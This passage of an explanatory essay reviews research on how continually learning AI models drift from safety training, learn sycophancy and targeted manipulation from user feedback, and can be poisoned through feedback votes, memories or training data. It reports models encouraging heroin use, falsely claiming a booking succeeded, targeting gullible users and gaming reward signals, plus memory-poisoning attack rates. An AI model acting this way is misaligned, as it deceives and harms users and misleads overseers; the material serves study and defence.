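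Llama changed little. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, became more misaligned during fine-tuning and then less so, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. Clymer and colleagues call the results inconclusive and could not explain why the two models differed. The experiment also leaves out the more worrying half of the hypothesis, in which developers keep selecting with imperfect tests.

A reader commenting on the essay raises what seems to me the most important objection, that damage to fine-tuning should return a model to something like its base version. The damaged model might behave badly and incoherently, but there is little reason to expect it to acquire a consistent set of harmful goals. The reader adds that if a company trains a model to complete tasks at any cost and gets a ruthless model, that is the predictable result of training on the wrong goal and shouldn't be called drift.

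Bach and colleagues found that the most damaging examples pull models towards their pretrained versions, which supports the objection. This is only partly reassuring, because a model with no goals of its own can still answer two-thirds of dangerous requests. The process the comment calls training on the wrong goal is also how CodeBot learns to give in. A company that retrains on users' reactions gets both random damage and a consistent push in one direction.

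Clymer and colleagues concluded that their hypothesis was probably false for the language-model agents of late 2025. They noted that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was not trained to be honest or harmless, produced written reasoning that seemed mostly benign. They were less sure about more capable systems, which might hide misalignment better and accumulate much longer memories.

### What happens over several updates

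To test whether damage accumulates over repeated updates, Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion weights on four tasks in a row: general instructions, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. They measured the attack success rate after each task and averaged the results.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
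| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| A random fifth of the examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| The fifth with a moderate push | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

In a separate test before any fine-tuning, the rate was 2.1% for the Qwen2.5 model and 3.2% for Llama.

The last row shows the remedy Bach and colleagues propose. Their software discards examples with extreme errors, calculates how much each remaining one would change the weights, and trains on the 20% closest to the middle. It needs no stored safety data but increases computation by 51%. The random row shows that training on less data explains only part of the benefit. Choosing the examples that would change the weights least made the models even safer, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

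These figures are averages over the four checkpoints, so they can't show whether each update made the model worse than the one before. The rates varied widely between checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 22.5 points for Llama under ordinary fine-tuning, so drift in this experiment looks more like a series of jumps than a steady change.

Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, did follow the change step by step, on models small enough to run on a laptop. They trained a single adapter on three tasks in turn, with 500 examples each: classifying central bank statements, school science and arithmetic. They did not test refusals. Instead they measured accuracy and how far the model's predictions on a fixed set of questions had moved from the original model's:

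$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_k \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_y p_k(y)\,\log\frac{p_k(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

Here $p_0(y)$ is the original model's probability that the next token is $y$, and $p_k(y)$ is the model's probability after $k$ updates. The result is 0 if the predictions are identical and grows as they diverge.

| Model | After finance | After science | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.02 | 3.68 | 8.02 |
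| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.49 | 0.66 | 3.80 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.47 | 0.37 | 3.27 |

The arithmetic data caused the largest jump in every model, and did so again when Paula and colleagues reversed the order of the tasks. It even made all three models worse at arithmetic. The training answers were bare numbers, which may have taught the models to skip their working. Qwen moved slightly back towards its original predictions after the science update, so later updates can also undo some drift.

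Checkpoints that had moved further also tended to be less accurate. The correlation was −0.68 over both orders, but it was −0.85 in the original order and only −0.29 in the reverse order, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. Paula and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to describe drift, but not yet to decide when to intervene.

These experiments cover much shorter sequences than the argument about drift requires.

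| Experiment | Updates in a row | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues | One, after safety training | Unsafe answers |
| Clymer and colleagues | One | Choices in dilemmas about power and the law |
| Paula and colleagues | Three | Accuracy and change in predictions |
| Bach and colleagues | Four | Unsafe answers, truthfulness and skills |

A model retrained every five hours goes through four updates in 20 hours. Each update in the experiments taught a whole new subject, so it was probably larger than one round of live retraining. Even so, the experiments provide very little evidence about what happens after hundreds of updates, and none of them involved training on users' reactions.

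### Losses that are easy to reverse

Some forgetting is superficial. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, started with a version of Llama-2-7B that refused every harmful request in a standard test. After they trained it on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent, it refused none of them. They then trained it on ten refusals, and its safety score rose back to about 99%.

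Ten examples are far too few to teach a model what is dangerous, so it must have kept that knowledge and stopped using it. Zheng and colleagues confirmed this pattern by training a model on biographies of invented people, which it could not have learned about anywhere else. After 150 steps of training on new people, its accuracy on questions about the old ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Briefly training it on half of the old questions brought its accuracy on the other half back to nearly 100%. Even at the end of the new training, the same method could restore accuracy to 96%.

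This makes repair easy, but it also means that safety training can be removed as easily as it can be restored. A company also has to notice the loss before it can repair it. Zheng and colleagues used an undamaged copy of the model to write the ten refusals, which is another reason to keep old checkpoints.

Developers can also prevent much of the loss by replaying old data during each update. Alssum and colleagues got their best overall results with a version called dark experience replay. For each stored request $x$, it keeps the scores $z$ that the safety-trained model gave to possible next tokens. It then trains the model to minimise

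$$\text{error on the new task} + \lambda\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the scores that the changing model gives now, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old behaviour counts. With 250 stored examples, the attack success rate after mathematics training was 0.5% instead of 66.0%. The model solved 22.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

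Replay can make a model too cautious. In a harder test, where the mathematics data included some harmful examples, the replay-trained model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues made only one update, so it is unclear whether a fixed set of 250 examples would still work after hundreds of updates.

Other remedies from research on forgetting give mixed results. Zheng and colleagues kept the layers nearest the input fixed, which raised accuracy on an old task from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried that don't use stored data reached at most 22%. In tests by Bach and colleagues, elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, cut the attack success rate from 36.7% to 17.4% on Qwen2.5 but only from 44.2% to 40.2% on Llama. A penalty for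 moving away from the original model's predictions barely helped.

Larger models may forget less. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that size and pretraining have greatly reduced forgetting, partly because updates for different tasks overlap less in wider networks. It points out that developers already train models in several stages on very different data, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. But safety training usually comes near the end of that process, so the success of staged training shows little about whether refusals survive later updates. Bach and colleagues also cite studies in which larger language models forgot more. Results from models with 8 billion weights or fewer are therefore an uncertain guide to the largest commercial models.

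A deeper remedy would be a character that resists change. *Open Character Training* found that character training produced traits that withstood hostile prompts better than those produced by two other methods. However, *character trained models can struggle to generalise* found that such traits held up in chat but weakened when the same model worked as an agent with tools, which is where much continual learning is likely to happen.

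A hostile prompt is also easier to resist than retraining, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) describes character training as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026, and *angles of attack for continual learning safety* lists a character that survives direct fine-tuning as a goal for future research.

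## Manipulation learned from user feedback

A model trained on users' reactions can get better reactions by giving better answers or by changing the people who judge the answers. Manipulation means influencing people in ways that bypass or exploit their judgement. A model can learn to manipulate users just because doing so is rewarded, even if nobody intended it.

### Persuasion, sycophancy and reward hacking

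Suppose a kidney transplant patient asks a chatbot whether he can skip a dose of his anti-rejection drug. If the chatbot explains the danger and he changes his mind, it has persuaded him with reasons he can check. If he says that one dose can't matter and the chatbot just agrees, that is sycophancy, which means agreeing or flattering at the expense of accuracy. If it steers him towards skipping the dose by leaving out the danger, because people who feel good give better ratings, it is manipulating him.

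Manipulation of this kind is a form of reward hacking, though most reward hacking doesn't involve manipulation. Composer's broken tool calls, for example, exploited a rule in Cursor's software without changing anyone's mind. Sycophancy is harder to separate from manipulation, because someone who hears enough agreement may end up believing things they would otherwise have doubted.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change (efficacy). A model can score high on one and low on the other. Training on users' reactions tends to keep the tactics that work, because it reinforces only those that earn reward.

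### How training finds it

A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, and some will happen to play down a risk. If users rate those replies higher, training makes such replies more likely. The next round of training starts with a model that plays down risks a little more often, and its replies vary around that new tendency. This can happen without the model having a plan or any concept of manipulation.

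A small group of users can supply most of the reward for manipulation. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for personal advice, and 20 of them are easily influenced. Among the other 980, 70% approve of honest advice and 30% approve of being told what they want to hear. Among the 20, those rates are 20% and 90%.

| What the model does | Approvals from the 980 | Approvals from the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
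| Honest with everyone | 686 | 4 | 690 |
| Validates everyone | 294 | 18 | 312 |
| Validates only the 20 | 686 | 18 | 704 |

Suppose the same update also improves the honest advice, so that 71% of the 980 users approve instead of 70%. That adds about 10 approvals, while validating the other 20 adds 14. Overall approval rises from 69.0% to 71.4%. This looks like ordinary progress, but almost 60% of the gain comes from 2% of the users. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none of the 20.

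What the model can detect about its users makes a big difference. Let $q$ be the share who are easily influenced, $g$ the extra approval from validating one of them, and $l$ the approval lost by validating anyone else. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, validating everyone pays only when

$$qg > (1-q)\,l, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

Here $g$ is 0.7 and $l$ is 0.4, so the threshold is about 36%. If the model can tell which users are easily influenced, validating those users increases its reward however few of them there are.

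### The 2024 experiments

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would produce such strategies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other language models, who rated the conversations. The researchers then trained it using the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones, and repeated the process with the updated model.

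They built four settings in which they expected trouble:

- In therapy conversations, users were tempted to do something harmful and approved of encouragement.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure about a risky action and enjoyed it if they went ahead.
- In political conversations, users liked agreement.

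Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the samples Williams and colleagues published, the trained model encourages a chef who has survived an overdose to take heroin before a food critic's visit. It also tells a couple that it has booked their anniversary dinner, although the reservation system has just returned an error.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users easy to influence. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to give the rest appropriate advice. It did this even when the notes didn't mention gullibility, so it could use other differences between the groups.

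Mixing in standard safety data was one of two remedies that helped less than the researchers expected. It had little effect on manipulation, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. But it improved the model's scores on public safety tests, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem was solved.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. In the therapy and political settings, it learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

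Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and they showed none at all when only 2% of users were easy to influence. The model's written reasoning didn't reliably expose the problem either, because the model nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

The same training also made Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion weights, more harmful. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers designed settings in which bad replies would be rewarded. They acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. The experiments are good evidence that training can teach a model to find and target easily influenced users if their reactions reward it, but they don't show how many real users react that way.

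### When the model cannot see what users want

Real users seldom say that they want validation. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what a model learns when users hide this wish. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for empathetic conversation, using a simulated user's emotional reaction as the reward. The runs differed only in the share of simulated users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, which ranged from 0% to 50%.

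They then gave each trained model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had found half of these posters at fault. Before training, the model cleared 34% of the at-fault posters, meaning it told them they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training raised this figure by 3 to 4 points, depending on which model judged the replies. On the lower estimate, a model trained with 50% validation-seekers would clear about half of the at-fault posters. Training without any validation-seekers left the figure at 34% to 36%.

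Asking the model for honesty did not measurably protect posters. The rate rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who didn't ask.

Zhang and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory to find out whether the model had lost the ability to recognise fault:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

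$H$ is the share of not-at-fault posters whom the model clears, $F$ is the share of at-fault posters whom it clears, and $z$ converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the model separates the two groups better, and a lower $c$ means it clears posters more readily, whether or not they are at fault. With $H = 0.61$ and $F = 0.34$, the untrained model has a $d'$ of about 0.69 and a $c$ of about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered $c$ by 0.46 and raised $d'$ by 0.12. The model still separated the two groups at least as well as before, but it cleared posters in both groups more readily.

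But when the model had access to each user's goal during training, it cleared at least 96% of validation-seekers, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals. This is close to the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

In the worked example, a model that can't tell users apart has no reason to change until 36% of them are easily influenced, but Zhang and colleagues' hidden-goal result showed a shift at much lower shares. One likely reason is that a model can become slightly more agreeable without validating everyone completely. Another is that the model rarely challenged users during training, so there were few chances to reward a challenge over agreement.

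A common sycophancy benchmark again missed most of the change. The Qwen models' scores stayed within about 4 points of the original, while the rate at which trained models cleared posters who were at fault rose by 6 to 25 points. The study's main weakness, like that of the 2024 work, is that its users were simulated. It also tested only single replies.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general condition for when this kind of shift occurs. Training makes a model agree more if its agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than its disagreeing ones. For a model that agrees with probability $p$, one round of training changes that probability by roughly

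$$\Delta p \approx \beta\, p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{disagree}})$$

where $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes and each $\bar r$ is an average reward. Most users don't have to prefer flattery for this to happen. Strong approval from a few can outweigh mild disapproval from many.

Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement just enough to stop it from increasing. Zhang and colleagues tested their own penalties, but the results varied between training runs, so they don't recommend them as a fix. They suggest checking the mix of users instead, or adding users who reward being challenged.

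### Training on real reactions and simulated audiences

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot using the hearts that Meta AI users can add to messages. Only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart, so the researchers trained a second model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot on live traffic, with at least a million prompts each.

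| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they leave, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to people who hadn't finished. This reward hacking is easy to see, but other effects raise more concern about manipulation. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be more open to influence. Safety scores fell in both trained versions. The predictor sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals and poorly distinguished accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

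Han and colleagues did not report any targeting of vulnerable users. However, their live test counted hearts, which don't measure whether a conversation left someone better off.

Companies may also train models to win over customers or voters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with about 8 billion weights to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that would appeal to simulated audiences. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons shown, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest increase was in one model's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The exception was the other model's posts, which contained less disinformation after training.

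El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This is only weak evidence that people reward deception, because about 97% of the trained model's pitches didn't misrepresent the product. But the slight increase in misrepresentation, from 2.28% to 2.60%, evidently didn't put people off enough to cancel the gain.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

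The best-documented case in a major product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users and was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers, but didn't measure how much each change contributed.

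OpenAI's automated evaluations before release looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. People in a small user trial seemed to like the new model, though some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update.

- On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished on Friday.
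- By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect.
- On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

By then the fault had reached a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. More time before launch might not have helped, since testers had already noticed something and the company overruled them.

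Slow updates probably helped afterwards, because OpenAI noticed the problem well before its next major update was due. If it had updated every five hours, as Cursor does, it would by then have trained later versions on users' approval of a sycophantic model, and each version might have done well in a small user trial before release.

This was mainly sycophancy, and OpenAI reported no sign that GPT-4o targeted vulnerable users. The fault affected the default personality that everyone used, which probably made it easier to notice. If the model had flattered only 2% of users, far fewer people could have reported it.

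### When changing the user pays

OpenAI concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But long-term satisfaction can also reward a system for changing its users. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analysed this problem mathematically. Most training methods assume that what a person wants is fixed. In their model it depends on a state of mind $\theta_t$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's actions can change. A system that maximises satisfaction as the person feels it at each moment is maximising

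$$U = r(\theta_1, s_1, a_1) + r(\theta_2, s_2, a_2) + \dots + r(\theta_H, s_H, a_H)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the system's action, $r$ is the person's rating of that action, given their state of mind at that step, and $H$ is how many steps ahead the system is trained to consider.

In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one scores +100. If leaving Bob alone scores zero, the total from influencing him is

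$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

This is positive once the system considers three or more steps, so the best strategy is to convert Bob, even though he would have objected beforehand.

If the system judges everything by Bob's original preferences, and he already believed in conspiracies when it learned them, it is rewarded for keeping him that way. Periodically asking him what he wants may not help, because he will keep requesting more of the same. Having the system consider fewer steps ahead removes the reward for slow influence, but some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and reduces the user's trust later, and a system that looks only a few steps ahead would ignore that loss of trust.

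Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. Each either rewards influence people wouldn't want or is so restrictive that doing nothing is often the best action. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

Whether a system acts on such an incentive depends partly on how people train it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), using a game in which an agent can give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round. They trained the agent only on its immediate reward, so it should never have given up the half point, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

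The researchers then ran many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents often began to invest in later rounds, although the reward hadn't changed. Agents that happened to invest scored better later, so the selection process copied them. This happened more often when replacements were more frequent, because there were more chances to select.

A company that compares versions of a chatbot on live users and keeps the best-rated one runs a similar selection process. In a simulated news service, the same method made users' interests change faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried moving agents between copies of the environment so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple games but not in the news simulation.

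Faster updating allows more rounds of both training and selection. If $\beta$ times the reward gap in the formula for agreement above is 0.1 in every round, a model that starts out agreeing half the time would agree about 60% of the time after four quarterly updates. After 50 updates, which take about ten days on a five-hour cycle, it would agree 99% of the time. Like the earlier estimates of drift, this assumes that each small, frequent update changes the model as much as a large, rare one.

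Fast updates alone do not reward a model for influencing users slowly. If Cursor trains on reactions that arrive within an hour, a reply gets no direct credit for how it changes the user a month later. Selecting between model versions could reward those slower effects, and so could training on longer tasks, where feedback comes later.

Personalisation strengthens the incentive more directly. A model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who judge it, so it can learn only the tactics that work on raters in general. Users reveal a great deal about themselves, and a memory feature stores it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalisation but warns that a model with this knowledge could find the arguments and emotional appeals most likely to overcome someone's resistance. The model might also gradually change what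 the person wants.

If each user had separate weights, the model wouldn't have to tell users apart. In the worked example, validating everyone wasn't the better strategy because only 2% of users were easily influenced. For an adapter trained only on one easily influenced person's reactions, that share, $q$, is 100%. Williams and colleagues also expect the effects they found to get worse with user-specific models. However, one person's feedback is noisy, so this learning would probably be slow. A private adapter also wouldn't make the model more agreeable with everyone else.

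### Whether users expose cheating

Cursor argues that annoyed users expose reward hacking. As Jackson and colleagues themselves say, this depends on the reward being one that "truly captures what users want". For code it often nearly does, because a program that crashes will crash however the programmer feels about the assistant.

Even so, Cursor caught Composer's excessive questions through its own monitoring, not through user complaints. Users also can't complain about a fault they haven't found, such as a security hole in code that otherwise works.

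The argument holds only if users notice the failure, connect it to the model and react in a way that affects the reward. They must also judge the failure by the standards they had before the model influenced them, and manipulation can change those standards. The GPT-4o episode only partly fits the argument. User feedback helped OpenAI recognise the problem within days, but the people in its earlier trial had liked the same model.

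Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide the most direct evidence from real conversations. They used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. The most common severe risk, that of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

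In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on these ratings could therefore reward harmful conversations. Replacing user ratings with a model's judgments may not solve this, because a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the riskier reply.

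Users' later reactions depended on the kind of harm. In one group of about 50 cases, users came to believe elaborate falsehoods that Claude had supported, and some ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Most users kept believing the falsehoods. In another group of about 50, users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted, and many regretted it immediately, making comments such as "it wasn't me". A reply can show the sender that a message was a mistake, whereas a false belief may never be tested in this way.

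Sharma and colleagues could see only what users said within a single conversation, so they would miss anyone who changed their mind later. People who leave ratings may not be typical users. The higher approval could reflect a real wish to hand over decisions, which isn't always harmful. The study compares existing conversations, so it can't show that training on ratings caused any of the behaviour.

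Cursor's argument therefore works better for some failures than for others.

| Failure | What could reveal it | Likely effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Code that does not run | An error message within minutes | A prompt penalty |
| A booking that was never made | Arriving at the restaurant | Approval first, and perhaps a complaint later |
| A message the user regrets sending | The other person's reply | A penalty if the user comes back to complain |
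| A false belief that the model supported | Someone else whom the user still trusts | Approval for as long as the belief lasts |

Waiting longer before counting a reaction would help with the booking and the message. Cursor already does something like this when it measures whether Composer's edits stay in the codebase. Waiting does not help with the false belief, and could make things worse if the user grows more convinced in the meantime. Catching that failure requires a judge whom the model has not been influencing.

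## Poisoned experience and spread between copies

An attacker can rate replies or publish documents to change what a system later does for other people, which security researchers call poisoning. Drift can happen without an attacker, as when users reward flattery, mostly without knowing that they are training anything.

If a frozen assistant without memory follows an instruction hidden in a web page, it carries nothing over to its next session. If the assistant keeps what it learns, one page can affect many later sessions, even after the page is gone. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) points out that there may be nothing unusual to detect, either when the material enters an agent's memory or when it takes effect weeks later.

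### Three entry points

| Entry point | What an outsider needs | Who gets the effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | An ordinary user account | Everyone who uses the next checkpoint | Restore an older checkpoint or retrain |
| Stored memories | A document, web page or email that the assistant will read | One user, or everyone who shares the store | Find the note and delete it |
| Training examples | A way to get text into the training data | Everyone who uses the model | Restore an older checkpoint or retrain |

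Experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) cast doubt on the reasons for considering feedback the safest of the three. One reason is that the model writes the replies and a voter can only reward or punish them, whereas someone who supplies training examples chooses every word. The paper lists two more reasons why people have considered feedback low-risk: thousands of honest votes should outweigh a few malicious ones, and training on preferences was thought to change a model's tone more than its knowledge.

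### What Tay learned

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot, though it is unclear how much Tay learned from them. Microsoft released it on Twitter and other messaging services on 23 March 2016, and advertised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within hours it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. In an apology two days later, the company said that some users had coordinated an attack that exploited a vulnerability, but it did not describe the vulnerability.

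Much of Tay's worst output involved no learning. It would repeat messages on request, so people could dictate the abuse. Tay also wrote some offensive replies without being asked to repeat anything. These may have come either from phrases it had picked up from users or from the public data Microsoft built it with, but Microsoft never published enough about the system to settle which. Tay is therefore good evidence that strangers can quickly take over what a public chatbot says, but weak evidence that they can change a model's weights.

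### Poisoned feedback

Hillel and colleagues tested the second possibility. Their attacker was one ordinary user who could only write prompts and vote on the replies. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 rated replies, 10% of which came from the attacker. They then asked it new questions.

Voting changed what the model treated as fact, though less effectively than direct access to the training data. When choosing between two statements, the model picked a false one about an invented animal between 51% and 65% of the time, up from 5% before training. For false financial headlines, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. When false examples were put directly into the training data, the model chose the falsehood 97% of the time.

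The planted claims were less likely to appear in answers to open-ended questions. Up to 2,000 poisoned examples about the invented animal or the false headlines did not change the model's answers. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, only 16% of answers contained the planted claim. Insecure code was much easier to plant. With 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote code with a known security weakness in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to shift a model towards something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

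The code result matters most for products like Composer, whose users may not notice a security hole. The model's scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed either, so an update gate that tests only for lost ability would probably approve such a checkpoint.

Honest votes did little to weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, probably because they all push the weights in one direction while ordinary examples push in many unrelated ones. Hillel and colleagues cite a similar finding about training data by Souly and colleagues (2025). If this pattern holds at commercial scale, having millions of users protects a model less than it seems to. But one in a hundred is a far larger share than a single attacker could contribute to the feedback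 on a product as busy as Tab, and the experiment did not test lower shares.

The effect also depended on the training method. It fell to about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones under direct preference optimisation, a common alternative. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to their main results, which seems to overstate the similarity. They used small open models, and a commercial provider may have safeguards that they could not test.

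As a defence, a company can limit how many votes from one account reach training and ignore votes on conversations in which the user dictated the possible answers. With a limit of five votes per account, an attacker who needs 100 votes must have 20 accounts, which is inconvenient for one person but easy for an organised group.

### Poisoned memories

To poison a memory, an outsider doesn't need an account or any contact with the user. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied documents that cause an assistant to save a false note about its user, such as a marketing page that makes it record a preference for one brand of drink. The note has an effect only if three things happen in turn:

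$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The researchers tested six models with 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. Some memories concerned the user's preferences and beliefs, and others concerned actions an agent might take. The ranges below cover all six models in a setup where the model itself selects what to save.

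| Stage | Preferences, related request | Preferences, unrelated request | Agent actions, related request | Agent actions, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 64–100% | 64–100% | 7–97% | 7–97% |
| Retrieved, if written | 90–95% | 3–8% | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Used, if retrieved | 42–85% | 0–6% | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| All three | 41–74% | 0–1% | 3–66% | 0–5% |

A false note about drinks will mostly affect the answers a user gets when shopping for drinks. This limits the damage but also makes it harder to notice, because the answers look like ordinary personalisation.

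Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5% of the false memories about agent actions, while GPT-5.4 saved 97%. The surrounding software accounts for some of the variation between models, since GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers ran it in a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. Rates fell for all six models when a separate program decided what to save, but such a program often runs after the conversation, too late for the assistant to block anything as it reads.

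Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the live web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi saved it in 22. The researchers had picked attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so the results confirm that the weakness exists in real products but are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed.

High reported success rates for memory poisoning need careful interpretation. One earlier attack reportedly succeeded over 95% of the time at planting a memory and over 70% of the time at changing behaviour on most datasets, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) attributes these results largely to idealised settings. Two later benchmarks still found high rates across many systems. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten undefended agents gave the attacker's preferred answer in 55% to 67% of tests,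 although they completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly when their memories were clean. Records from other agents or software tools did more damage than what users typed.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) found that poison reached later tasks in all five memory systems it covered, though the extent varied widely. Mem0 took in the harmful material in 61% of attempts, or 77% when the attack was tuned to the memory system. Some attempts may have failed because Mem0's rewriting can drop part of an attack, just as it can drop a user's doubts about coffee.

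The simplest defence is to instruct the model not to save memories just because an outside document tells it to. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, a carefully tuned instruction cut the share of false preferences that Kimi-K2.6 saved from 95% to 6%, but an attack adapted to that instruction raised it to 65%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share stayed at zero with the same defence. Instructions like these didn't stop the models from saving what users asked them to.

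Another defence is to look for poisoned documents. A detector that read the models' internal activity could rank a poisoned document above a clean one more than 95% of the time. In practice, attacks would be rare, so false alarms could far outnumber real ones. If one document in 10,000 is poisoned, a detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 105 false alarms for every attack it caught. Records of where each memory came from would help people check the alarms.

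### Why piecemeal material is harder to screen

A system that learns from use gets its training examples one conversation at a time. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that harmful examples will be harder to catch when they arrive this way than when they are in a complete fine-tuning dataset, and simple statistics help explain why.

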